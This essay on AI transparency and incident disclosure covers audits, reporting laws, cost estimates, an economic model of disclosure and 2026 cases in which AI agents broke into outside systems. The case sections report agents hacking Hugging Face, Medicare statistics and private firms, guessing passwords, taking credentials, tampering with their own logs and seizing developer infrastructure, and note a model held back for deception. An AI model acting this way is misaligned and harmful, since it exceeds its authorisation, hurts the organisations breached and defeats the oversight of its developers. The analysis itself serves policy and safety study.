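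Audits address the worry that companies will withhold information they do not want others to know. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of energy companies, which did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about the climate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with secure access to private information verify developers' claims. The audits would treat intentional misuse and unintended behaviour as separate categories, alongside information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. To assess the risk of misuse, an auditor might try to defeat the safeguards or find out whether staff could copy the weights. To look for unexpected behaviour, an auditor might read training records and interview the people who ran the tests. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice,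 and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible.

Confidential reports can include details that would be dangerous to publish. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models report every quarter on their security, their test results and any large training runs planned for the next six months. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which concern misuse, and of whether it could copy itself, which concern unexpected behaviour. The department relied on Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked. New York's law is narrower. It requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the law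 firm Davis Polk. Officials could use these summaries to learn about unreleased models, like the main one behind the Hugging Face breach, before an accident made them public.

### The costs and the replies

Transparency measures most obviously take staff time. The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that no more than 15 companies would have to file them. If all 15 did, they would spend an average of about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time, which comes to about $33,000 at $100 an hour. CCIA, a technology trade association, still called the schedule too heavy a burden in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) and asked for reports once or twice a year instead.

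Those hours cover answering the department's questions, but not running the tests it asks about. Full compliance with a broader law costs more. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of about $600,000 to make one high-risk system comply with the Act, and $100,000 a year after that. For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with a strict draft of the Act at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a $100 million model. Even if The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, underestimated the cost severalfold, a frontier developer could still afford to comply.

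Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of this information for their own use, which is the best reply to the cost objection. Governments can keep the extra cost low by agreeing on one format and not asking for the same facts twice. The reply is weaker for ordinary businesses that keep no such records. California officially estimated that one set of risk assessments under its privacy law would cost the businesses covered a total of $89 million to $354 million in the first year, according to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*.

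Disclosure can also give away trade secrets. Suppose a developer has spent $20 million finding out which mix of training data makes a model good at programming. If it had to publish that mix, rivals would get it for free, and companies would have less reason to do such research. Bommasani and colleagues reply that developers can publish whatever their competitors already know and give more sensitive facts to the government alone.

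Another reply is that developers can disclose results instead of methods. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) discuss systems that make decisions about people, such as job applicants. They argue that a company can publish its system's error rates, including how they differ between groups, without revealing how the system works. Amazon once developed a program for screening CVs that systematically disadvantaged women. Separate error rates for men and women could have shown outsiders the problem without disclosing any code. Cofone and Strandburg also warn that a company may claim trade secrecy to hide poor performance. They would require a company with suspicious error rates to justify those rates or disclose more.

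Publishing some kinds of information helps attackers. If a researcher publishes the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a toxin, thousands of people can copy it the same day, and it may work on other companies' models too. The usual response is to publish a general description of the risk and give the details first to people who can fix the problem. Software researchers commonly wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, and sometimes 30 days longer. Landolt and colleagues warn that AI is making this delay less effective. Attackers can use AI to find the same flaw independently, and the time needed to turn a published fix into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

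AI models also lack a good equivalent of a software patch. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on language models whose developers publish the weights, training data and training code. It found that quick ways of removing a dangerous ability are not robust, and that a thorough fix would probably require retraining the model. Nobody can force people who run their own copies to use a filter. A 90-day wait may therefore end without a fix. The developer can still disclose that a weakness exists and how serious it is, but publishing the details may do more harm than good however long the developer waits.

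Testing exposes a developer to legal risk, and publishing the results adds to it. Suppose a developer reports in January that its coding agent ignored an explicit limit in three of 100 tests, and in June the agent deletes a customer's records. The customer's lawyer can use the January report to show that the developer foresaw the harm. Bommasani and colleagues reply that common disclosure standards can reduce a careful company's liability, because it can show that it followed good practice. This mainly helps developers that fixed the fault or warned their customers, but one purpose of liability is to make the others pay.

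A disadvantage for the developer is therefore not always a disadvantage for society. Zingg and colleagues note that publishing training data also increases the developer's legal risk, because anyone can search the data for copyrighted works. The owners of those works would see this as a benefit.

Privacy is a problem mainly for incident reports and training data. If a developer published a teenager's conversations with a chatbot before a suicide, classmates might recognise the teenager even without a name. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the vast majority of useful disclosures contain nothing personal, though training data and detailed records of use may be exceptions. A developer can publish how many conversations mentioned suicide and how the model responded, and show the conversations only to investigators, but the public would then have to trust the investigators' account.

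People who want stricter rules complain instead that disclosure may change nothing. A developer might publish 200 pages about its models every year without anyone acting differently, which critics call "transparency washing". SB 53 is open to this criticism. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. On that description, a developer could comply by admitting that it does very little. Readers may also be unable to compare companies' disclosures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the best way to model these risks, so two developers that both report a "low" risk may mean different things.

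Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this complaint. They warn that transparency does not by itself guarantee accountability or repair any harm, and that developers can disclose only what they know. They reply that public disclosure lets journalists, researchers and campaigners put pressure on companies, and that governments should plan in advance how they will use the information. Without a set consequence, disclosure works mainly by embarrassing companies, so a regulator might announce, for example, that any model above a published danger threshold needs an outside audit before release.

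### How much disclosure is free

Bommasani and colleagues also claim that developers can disclose a good deal more before they face any real trade-off. They strongly believe that AI companies have not reached the Pareto frontier, where a company could become more transparent only by giving up some other benefit, such as security or commercial advantage. Their reason is that the technology and its norms are still immature.

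This claim clearly holds for some facts, such as how long outside testers had with a model before its release, whether the developer paid them and whether it limited what they could publish. Disclosing these facts would give little help to an attacker or a rival, and readers need them to judge what the tests are worth. The claim is harder to accept for the details of safeguards, where disclosure conflicts with security almost immediately. Bommasani and colleagues support the claim with principles rather than measurements, and it will become less true as companies disclose more.

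Companies don't volunteer much of the information they could disclose with almost no harm to society, partly because disclosure can harm the developer far more. A developer that gave its testers only three days, for example, might lose customers by admitting it, even though the public would be better informed. A company's silence is therefore only weak evidence that disclosure would do society real damage.

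### Why some developers stay silent

A simple economic model shows how much a private cost can matter. Suppose developers' products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its product's score and can prove it to buyers, who pay a price equal to the safety they expect.

If disclosure is free, nearly everyone discloses. If all developers start out silent, buyers expect average safety and pay 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 can then get a better price by disclosing. Once they do, buyers know that the silent developers score below 0.5 and pay them only 0.25, so those above 0.25 disclose too. This continues until only the very worst developers have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it worked perfectly, no law would be needed to make developers disclose.

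Now suppose that disclosure costs c, in the same units as the price. Let t be the score at which a developer does equally well either way. By disclosing, it gets a price of t and pays c. By staying silent along with everyone below it, it gets the average of the silent group, which is t/2. So:

t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Developers that stay silent | Price they receive |
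|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The worst fifth | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | The worst half | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | The worst four-fifths | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

When disclosure costs 0.4, buyers learn little from silence, because silent developers' scores range from 0 to 0.8. These developers also have no reason to improve if their scores would stay below 0.8, since one that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 still receives 0.4.

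The model assumes that developers know how safe their products are, but AI developers often do not. Anthropic found one of its intrusions seven months after it happened. Ignorance also gives other developers somewhere to hide. Suppose that disclosure is free, but half of all developers, good and bad alike, have never tested their products. Buyers cannot distinguish them from developers that ran tests and disliked the results. A tested developer at the threshold t now does equally well either way when t equals the average of everyone who is silent:

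t = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5t × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5t)

The solution is about 0.41, so the worst 41% of the developers that ran tests stay silent even though disclosure costs nothing.

Buyers in the model can also rely on what developers disclose. If nobody could check, a developer with a score of 0.1 could claim 0.9, so buyers would ignore every claim and pay everyone 0.5. Claims about AI are unusually hard to check. According to Zingg and colleagues, users have to trust even a developer that publishes everything to some extent. They cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data, because training a frontier model twice on the same data does not produce the same weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training.

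The model also assumes that buyers pay for safety, but they pay mainly for their own safety. When third parties such as Hugging Face bear the harm, developers have little commercial reason to disclose a risk, even if disclosure is free and everyone believes what they disclose.

### Duties, tiers and legal protection

A legal duty to disclose prevents developers from staying silent and lets readers compare them all on the same facts. But it also makes developers pay for disclosure even when it isn't worth the cost. In the model with a cost of 0.4, only a fifth of developers disclose voluntarily. Requiring the other four-fifths to disclose raises the average cost per developer by 0.32, which is worthwhile only if the information leads to safer products or better choices worth more than that.

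Like the threat of lawsuits, a duty to disclose known dangers may discourage a developer from looking for them. Legislators can also require or reward testing. Bommasani and colleagues suggest excusing developers from some incident reporting if they test a model well enough before release and publish a summary. This exemption would mean losing reports about problems the tests had missed. Companies also may not report even when required to. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of reactions to vaccines.

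American constitutional law limits what such a duty can cover, because forcing a company to publish something may violate its freedom of speech. Courts are more likely to accept a requirement to publish factual, uncontroversial information if it is not too burdensome. A duty to publish the number of failed tests is therefore legally safer than a duty to publish an opinion about whether a model is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable harms and widening it later, since broad criteria can make the important reports hard to find. But a narrow list gives no early warning of harms outside it, and California's definition probably excluded the intrusions of July 2026.

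Tiered disclosure gives different people different amounts of information. The public might learn that a model had failed a test for biological weapons and what the developer did about it. An auditor might see the full results, and only a regulator might see the questions and the model's answers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. Existing laws mix public and private tiers. California requires developers to post transparency reports on their websites, while similar duties in the EU involve disclosure directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. California exempts incident reports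 from public records laws for the same purpose, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

Tiered disclosure reduces public scrutiny somewhat. A journalist cannot point out a danger that an official has overlooked if only the official has the report, and a company may redact something merely because it is embarrassing. Tiered disclosure also requires a regulator with enough staff to read what companies send. An analysis for the California Legislature of an earlier version of SB 53 estimated that the state's Department of Justice would spend a few million dollars a year reviewing reports, investigating and enforcing the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite a federal estimate that a much larger programme of compulsory cyber incident reporting would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed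 the cost.

Some facts will come out only if employees or outside researchers reveal them. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report safety risks, requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, and lets successful whistleblowers recover their lawyers' fees. Bommasani and colleagues note that whistleblower laws often protect only people who report lawbreaking. An employee who revealed that a company had released a model in violation of its own safety policy might have no protection, because the release may have been legal. Covering such cases, and contractors as well as employees, would bring more problems to light, but companies would lose some control over their secrets and might have to respond to false alarms. Requiring people to report through a secure channel to a regulator reduces these drawbacks.

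Many developers' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that finds safety flaws, so independent researchers who do it may lose access or be sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith. A safe harbour would make it harder for developers to ban suspicious users quickly, and would give criminals a reason to pose as researchers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose protecting only those who follow established good practice.

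Companies may also report more incidents if they can do so without blame, as confidential reporting in aviation has long allowed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for American aviation, combined with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. However, an anonymous report cannot be used to hold a company responsible, and it would not alert victims who had not noticed an intrusion, like some of those in Anthropic's cases.

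## How organisations have weighed risk against disclosure

AI companies had to decide how much to tell outsiders long before any law required them to disclose risks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text fairly convincingly, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It published a research paper and a version less than a tenth the size, and planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse.

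Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that nobody could check its claims without the model. In August two recent graduates published a model as large as OpenAI's full one, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By then OpenAI had released a half-size version. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from OpenAI's half-size and full models, which scored 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 respectively. OpenAI released the full model in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

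That outcome does not show whether the delay was wise. Criminals may have had little use for GPT-2 because its text tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own computers. The replica shows that one company's restraint may delay a model's spread only briefly, in this case by about six months.

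In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full GPT-2 model and publicised the danger. Later disputes have mostly been about companies selling models without disclosing some of what they know about the dangers.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover how a company built the model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI.

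The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

Changes in method probably account for part of the fall. The researchers replaced many indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But adding these companies does not explain why OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computation and energy it had used to train its model, but did not do so in 2025.

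The index also measures only roughly how openly a company discusses danger, because an indicator about energy use counts as much as one about risk. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the models' effects. Most published test results for both abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

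The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, and may disclose more because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that publish their models' weights are not always open about other things. Among those that do, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

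Models that developers use for their own research are harder still for outsiders to assess. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list facts that developers should disclose about such models, and reasons why a developer might not want to. The reasons are the researchers' own, not statements by developers:

- The share of computing power that goes to internal models could reveal a company's research strategy, and rivals might speed up in response.
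- Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a model with bad aims, to evade them.
- An admission that models work for long periods with little human oversight could attract criticism from the public and regulators.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can deal with most of these problems by publishing summaries, delaying publication, or giving the details to auditors and regulators in confidence. They concede that confidentiality cannot fully remove a company's worry about criticism, because the auditor or regulator may also dislike what the company is doing. For everyone else, the possibility of such criticism is a reason for disclosure.

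Developers have already shared a lot of information in confidence. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave their most capable internal models and much unpublished information to METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, for a report in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Charnock and colleagues describe a separate exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Companies can therefore keep information from the public and still allow some outside scrutiny, although all these companies chose to take part.

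### Four disclosures of 2026

Developers faced a harder choice when they learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Their responses differed widely in speed and detail.

| Case | Developer found out | Victim told | Public told | Outside investigation and its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 19–20 July, more than a week after the intrusion began | Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, six days on site, mainly covering 7–13 July |
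| OpenAI and Medicare statistics | By 12 August, almost eight weeks after the intrusion | 10 September | Late September, by the prime minister | Government taskforce, with technical information from OpenAI |
| Google and three companies | Late July, about two months after the intrusions | Google has not given a date | 18 September, after a newspaper asked | None reported |
| Anthropic's test incidents | 24 July for three; August for a fourth, from January | 27 July for the first three, though one was hard to reach; by 9 September for the fourth | 30 July and 9 September | Anthropic assembled transcripts for METR, but published its own assessment |

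#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI had little chance to keep this breach quiet, because Hugging Face announced it first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face the next day whether its own data was safe. Two days later an internal alarm went off, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the following day.

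OpenAI then let outsiders examine what had happened. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment for the work (METR, 2026). On 26 August the investigators published 91 pages, and OpenAI published 37 pages of its own.

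The investigators counted 1,200 agents that had used the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also described how the agents had tried extensively to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A regulator would want to know this when deciding whether the agents had deceived their developer, one of the conditions in California's definition of a critical safety incident.

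METR lists several subjects as out of scope: earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation, and its planned fixes. The outside investigators could therefore explain what the agents did during the main attack, but not why OpenAI had missed the warnings in the weeks before. OpenAI could also remove information from their report. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

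OpenAI's report omits the prompt the company gave the agents, and OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it. Outsiders need the prompt to judge how far the instructions encouraged the attack. Hugging Face had published a more technical account four weeks earlier, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

#### OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics

In June, OpenAI was training an unreleased model to answer research questions from published statistics. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), got into a non-public part of the statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands, wrote files, and took internal files,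 credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

The company's review also found activity at three other public bodies. Agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department, and obtained configuration data and logs from a crime statistics office in New South Wales. They tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They did download some data from the Institute, which OpenAI thinks was already public.

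Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The model got into the site early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the site, 29 days later, in an email to an address for public tip-offs. Staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

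ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Companies have reason to check, since false alarms waste other people's time, but the checking did not produce an accurate account. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas the company's later statement said the model had retrieved some. Officials repeated the earlier version in a briefing for their minister. The flaw stayed open for a month after OpenAI knew about it, and anyone else could have used it.

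Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then it had cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned and paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had learned to inform people early, even with partial information. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* adds that OpenAI had since told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours and would support compulsory disclosure of incidents.

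In early September, before the Medicare case became public, OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, TNW reports. Researchers then said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten sites the company had not disclosed. On 16 September OpenAI published its own reporting framework and six other cases. It promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Counted from when the security team recorded the Medicare incident, the 12 business days would have ended on 28 August.

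It was reasonable not to publish the flaw before Services Australia could fix it, but OpenAI delayed telling the victim too.

The breached agency was not eager for publicity either. Its chief information security officer wrote to a minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Staff worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. So a duty to report to the government would have got the site repaired sooner, but might not have informed the public any sooner.

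#### Google's Gemini

In May, Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers, gave Gemini a hacking exercise. The model had to get information from a fictional company that happened to share a real company's name. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular accidentally left internet access open and that, in one run, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real company's system. In two other runs, it found credentials in public code repositories and used them to enter two more companies' systems. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the system as real.

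Irregular told Google about the incident in late July. According to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but told the public only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google did not name the companies or the version of Gemini.

Google thought an AI model's hacks of three firms during a security test did not warrant public disclosure because they had done no harm. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google compared the hacks to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak, because a company with a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws. Jack Cable, who runs a security start-up, replied that models were going beyond their limits and carrying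 out real cyberattacks.

Disclosing Gemini's three intrusions would have shown the public that the mistake behind the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July had affected another of the largest developers. Google could fairly argue that this would have added little, since the same contractor, Irregular, had made the same mistake and itself said that the case was not a new problem. However, Google was also asking people to trust its account of the model's behaviour. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not count the incidents as misalignment, because Gemini had stopped. Anthropic was at first similarly reassured by a model that stopped by itself, then found that the model kept attacking in most reruns. Without access to Gemini's records, outsiders cannot tell whether it would reliably stop or only happened to stop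 in these cases.

#### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic was quick to disclose intrusions that nobody else had made public. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. Although the contractor's environment had been at fault, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible.

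Anthropic chose an automated search partly so that it could disclose quickly, but the search missed the fourth incident. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an outside reviewer, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The July account also described the models' behaviour too favourably, and Anthropic revised it in September. People had an incomplete account for six weeks, which was probably better than none because the affected organisations could act on it.

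When Anthropic published its first findings, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI systems' hacking abilities, said he suspected that other leading companies had incidents they had not detected or disclosed. ARY News' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests* (2026) reported this on 31 July, seven weeks before Google confirmed its three cases. OpenAI later disclosed that in May its agents had also hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes free software.

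These disclosures helped other developers as well as the public. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic then notified Irregular, which alerted Google around the same time. A developer that discloses a failure bears embarrassment and legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to rivals and others who can now look for the same fault, so even honest developers will tend to disclose too little.

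### Holding back a model, and a rulebook

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because people might misuse it, but it has also held back a model because of the model's own behaviour. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

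The decision shows that safety tests can delay a valuable product, though the delay was short in this case, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is weaker evidence of openness, because a developer loses less by admitting that a model failed its tests before any customer has it than by admitting a fault in a product already on sale.

Governments also keep secrets, such as the Trump administration's unpublished framework for testing new models. Hiding the test questions makes sense for security, because if they were published, a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which abilities officials worry about most. These reasons do not apply to the procedure, such as how long a review takes and who decides. Without those facts, outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat competing developers alike or whether the tests affect releases.

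### Businesses away from the frontier

Most businesses that use AI face small decisions about disclosure, such as whether a team should spend a week documenting a product's limits or adding a feature, and will never have to explain why their agent broke into a government website.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" here includes fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. Most of the studies used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Others used surveys or workshops.

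The review found that practitioners know more about these issues than they did in 2019, that the work has become more routine, and that more companies use guidelines and software tools for it. But many practitioners still lack training and support from their employers, and general-purpose tools often do not suit the product they are building. A team may therefore disclose little because nobody has the time or skill to find out what there is to disclose. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators focus more on whether companies can carry out a rule than on whether they follow a procedure. They also suggest that the prospect of regulation alone can lead companies to build up the necessary staff and skills.

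The evidence is limited in several ways. Of the 161 studies, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included any from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft, which sells AI. People who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so actual practice may be worse than these studies found. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so the research describes obstacles better than it shows how to remove them. The search for studies ended in August 2025, a year before some of the EU's transparency duties for businesses began to apply.

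Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied how one start-up's team reacts to legal requirements. The start-up makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers, and employs about ten people in development and related roles. The researchers drew 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act, on subjects such as documentation, risk management, transparency and human oversight. In a workshop, the team noted what it already did about each requirement and proposed ways to meet it. Participants then ranked the proposals by likely impact and effort.

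The team's developers already wanted to do some of what was required, and their current practice met other requirements. They saw the rest as administrative overhead. They prioritised requirements that would help users or their own work, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking.

Developers may neglect transparency measures, because the main purpose of these measures is often to let outsiders check something. Suppose a law requires a log of every change to a model. Programmers will probably keep the log accurate if they also use it to trace faults, but if only an inspector reads it, they may fill it in just before an inspection. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that developers are more likely to take a requirement seriously when they understand whom it protects.

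A study of one small company cannot show how common these attitudes are. The company was probably more willing than most, since it already held an international certificate for managing AI and was preparing for rules that did not yet apply to its products. Jarvers was both a researcher and the company's AI governance officer, which gave him unusual access but also an interest in the exercise going well. An outside researcher helped run the workshop to limit this bias. If even this team regarded some requirements as box-ticking, less willing companies probably would too.

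### Security, lawyers, competition or habit

Companies seldom publish their reasons for silence, so outsiders have to infer them from what companies withhold and when.

Security is a good reason to withhold some technical details, but it explains little of the silence in 2026. Gemini got in with guessed passwords and credentials that were already public, so a description of the attack would have taught criminals nothing. In the Medicare case, silence made security worse. Security also doesn't explain why a company would stop publishing its energy use.

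Legal exposure better explains silence about incidents. After OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, state attorneys general sent it letters and subpoenas. Australia's taskforce began to consider whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend publishing good test results but not accounts of failures. But Anthropic faced similar risks and published within a week. Fear of lawsuits may therefore discourage disclosure, but a company's priorities also matter.

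As an explanation for secrecy, competition fits best for what goes into a model. Training data and computing power are among the subjects companies disclose least about, and rivals could learn from both. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM is not competing to build the most capable model and has less to lose. Competition discourages companies from disclosing incidents mostly through reputation. A developer that admits to an intrusion looks careless beside a rival that has said nothing, even if the rival has not checked for intrusions.

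Habit, or the lack of a settled routine, best explains the Medicare case. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the intrusion, it would not have emailed the victim. Its security team seems to have treated the intrusion as an ordinary software flaw and reported it through the usual channel for those. Kwon said the company had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions and should have consulted more people about it. Services Australia had no routine for such an email either, and at first rated the incident as low impact. Habit explains Google's conduct less well, because Google notified the victims and the authorities and then decided that the public did not need to know.

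Outside pressure also affected the timing. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face breach within two days of the alarm, when the victim had already announced it, but took at least 29 days to warn Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. OpenAI had much the same lawyers, rivals and security concerns in both cases, so these probably don't explain the difference. However, these are only two cases, and OpenAI may have thought the Australian one less serious. Companies can also act without a victim's complaint, as Anthropic did when it disclosed intrusions that two of its victims had not noticed, although this came only days after OpenAI's admission had put the whole industry under scrutiny.

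Organisations' reasons for not disclosing incidents call for different remedies. Confidential reporting can address worries about security and competition, and legal protection can address the fear of lawsuits. Where organisations stay silent out of habit, a deadline and a named contact may be enough. None of these four reasons is a good one for leaving a victim unaware that someone has its passwords, so a duty to warn victims within days is easier to justify than a duty to publish everything that quickly.
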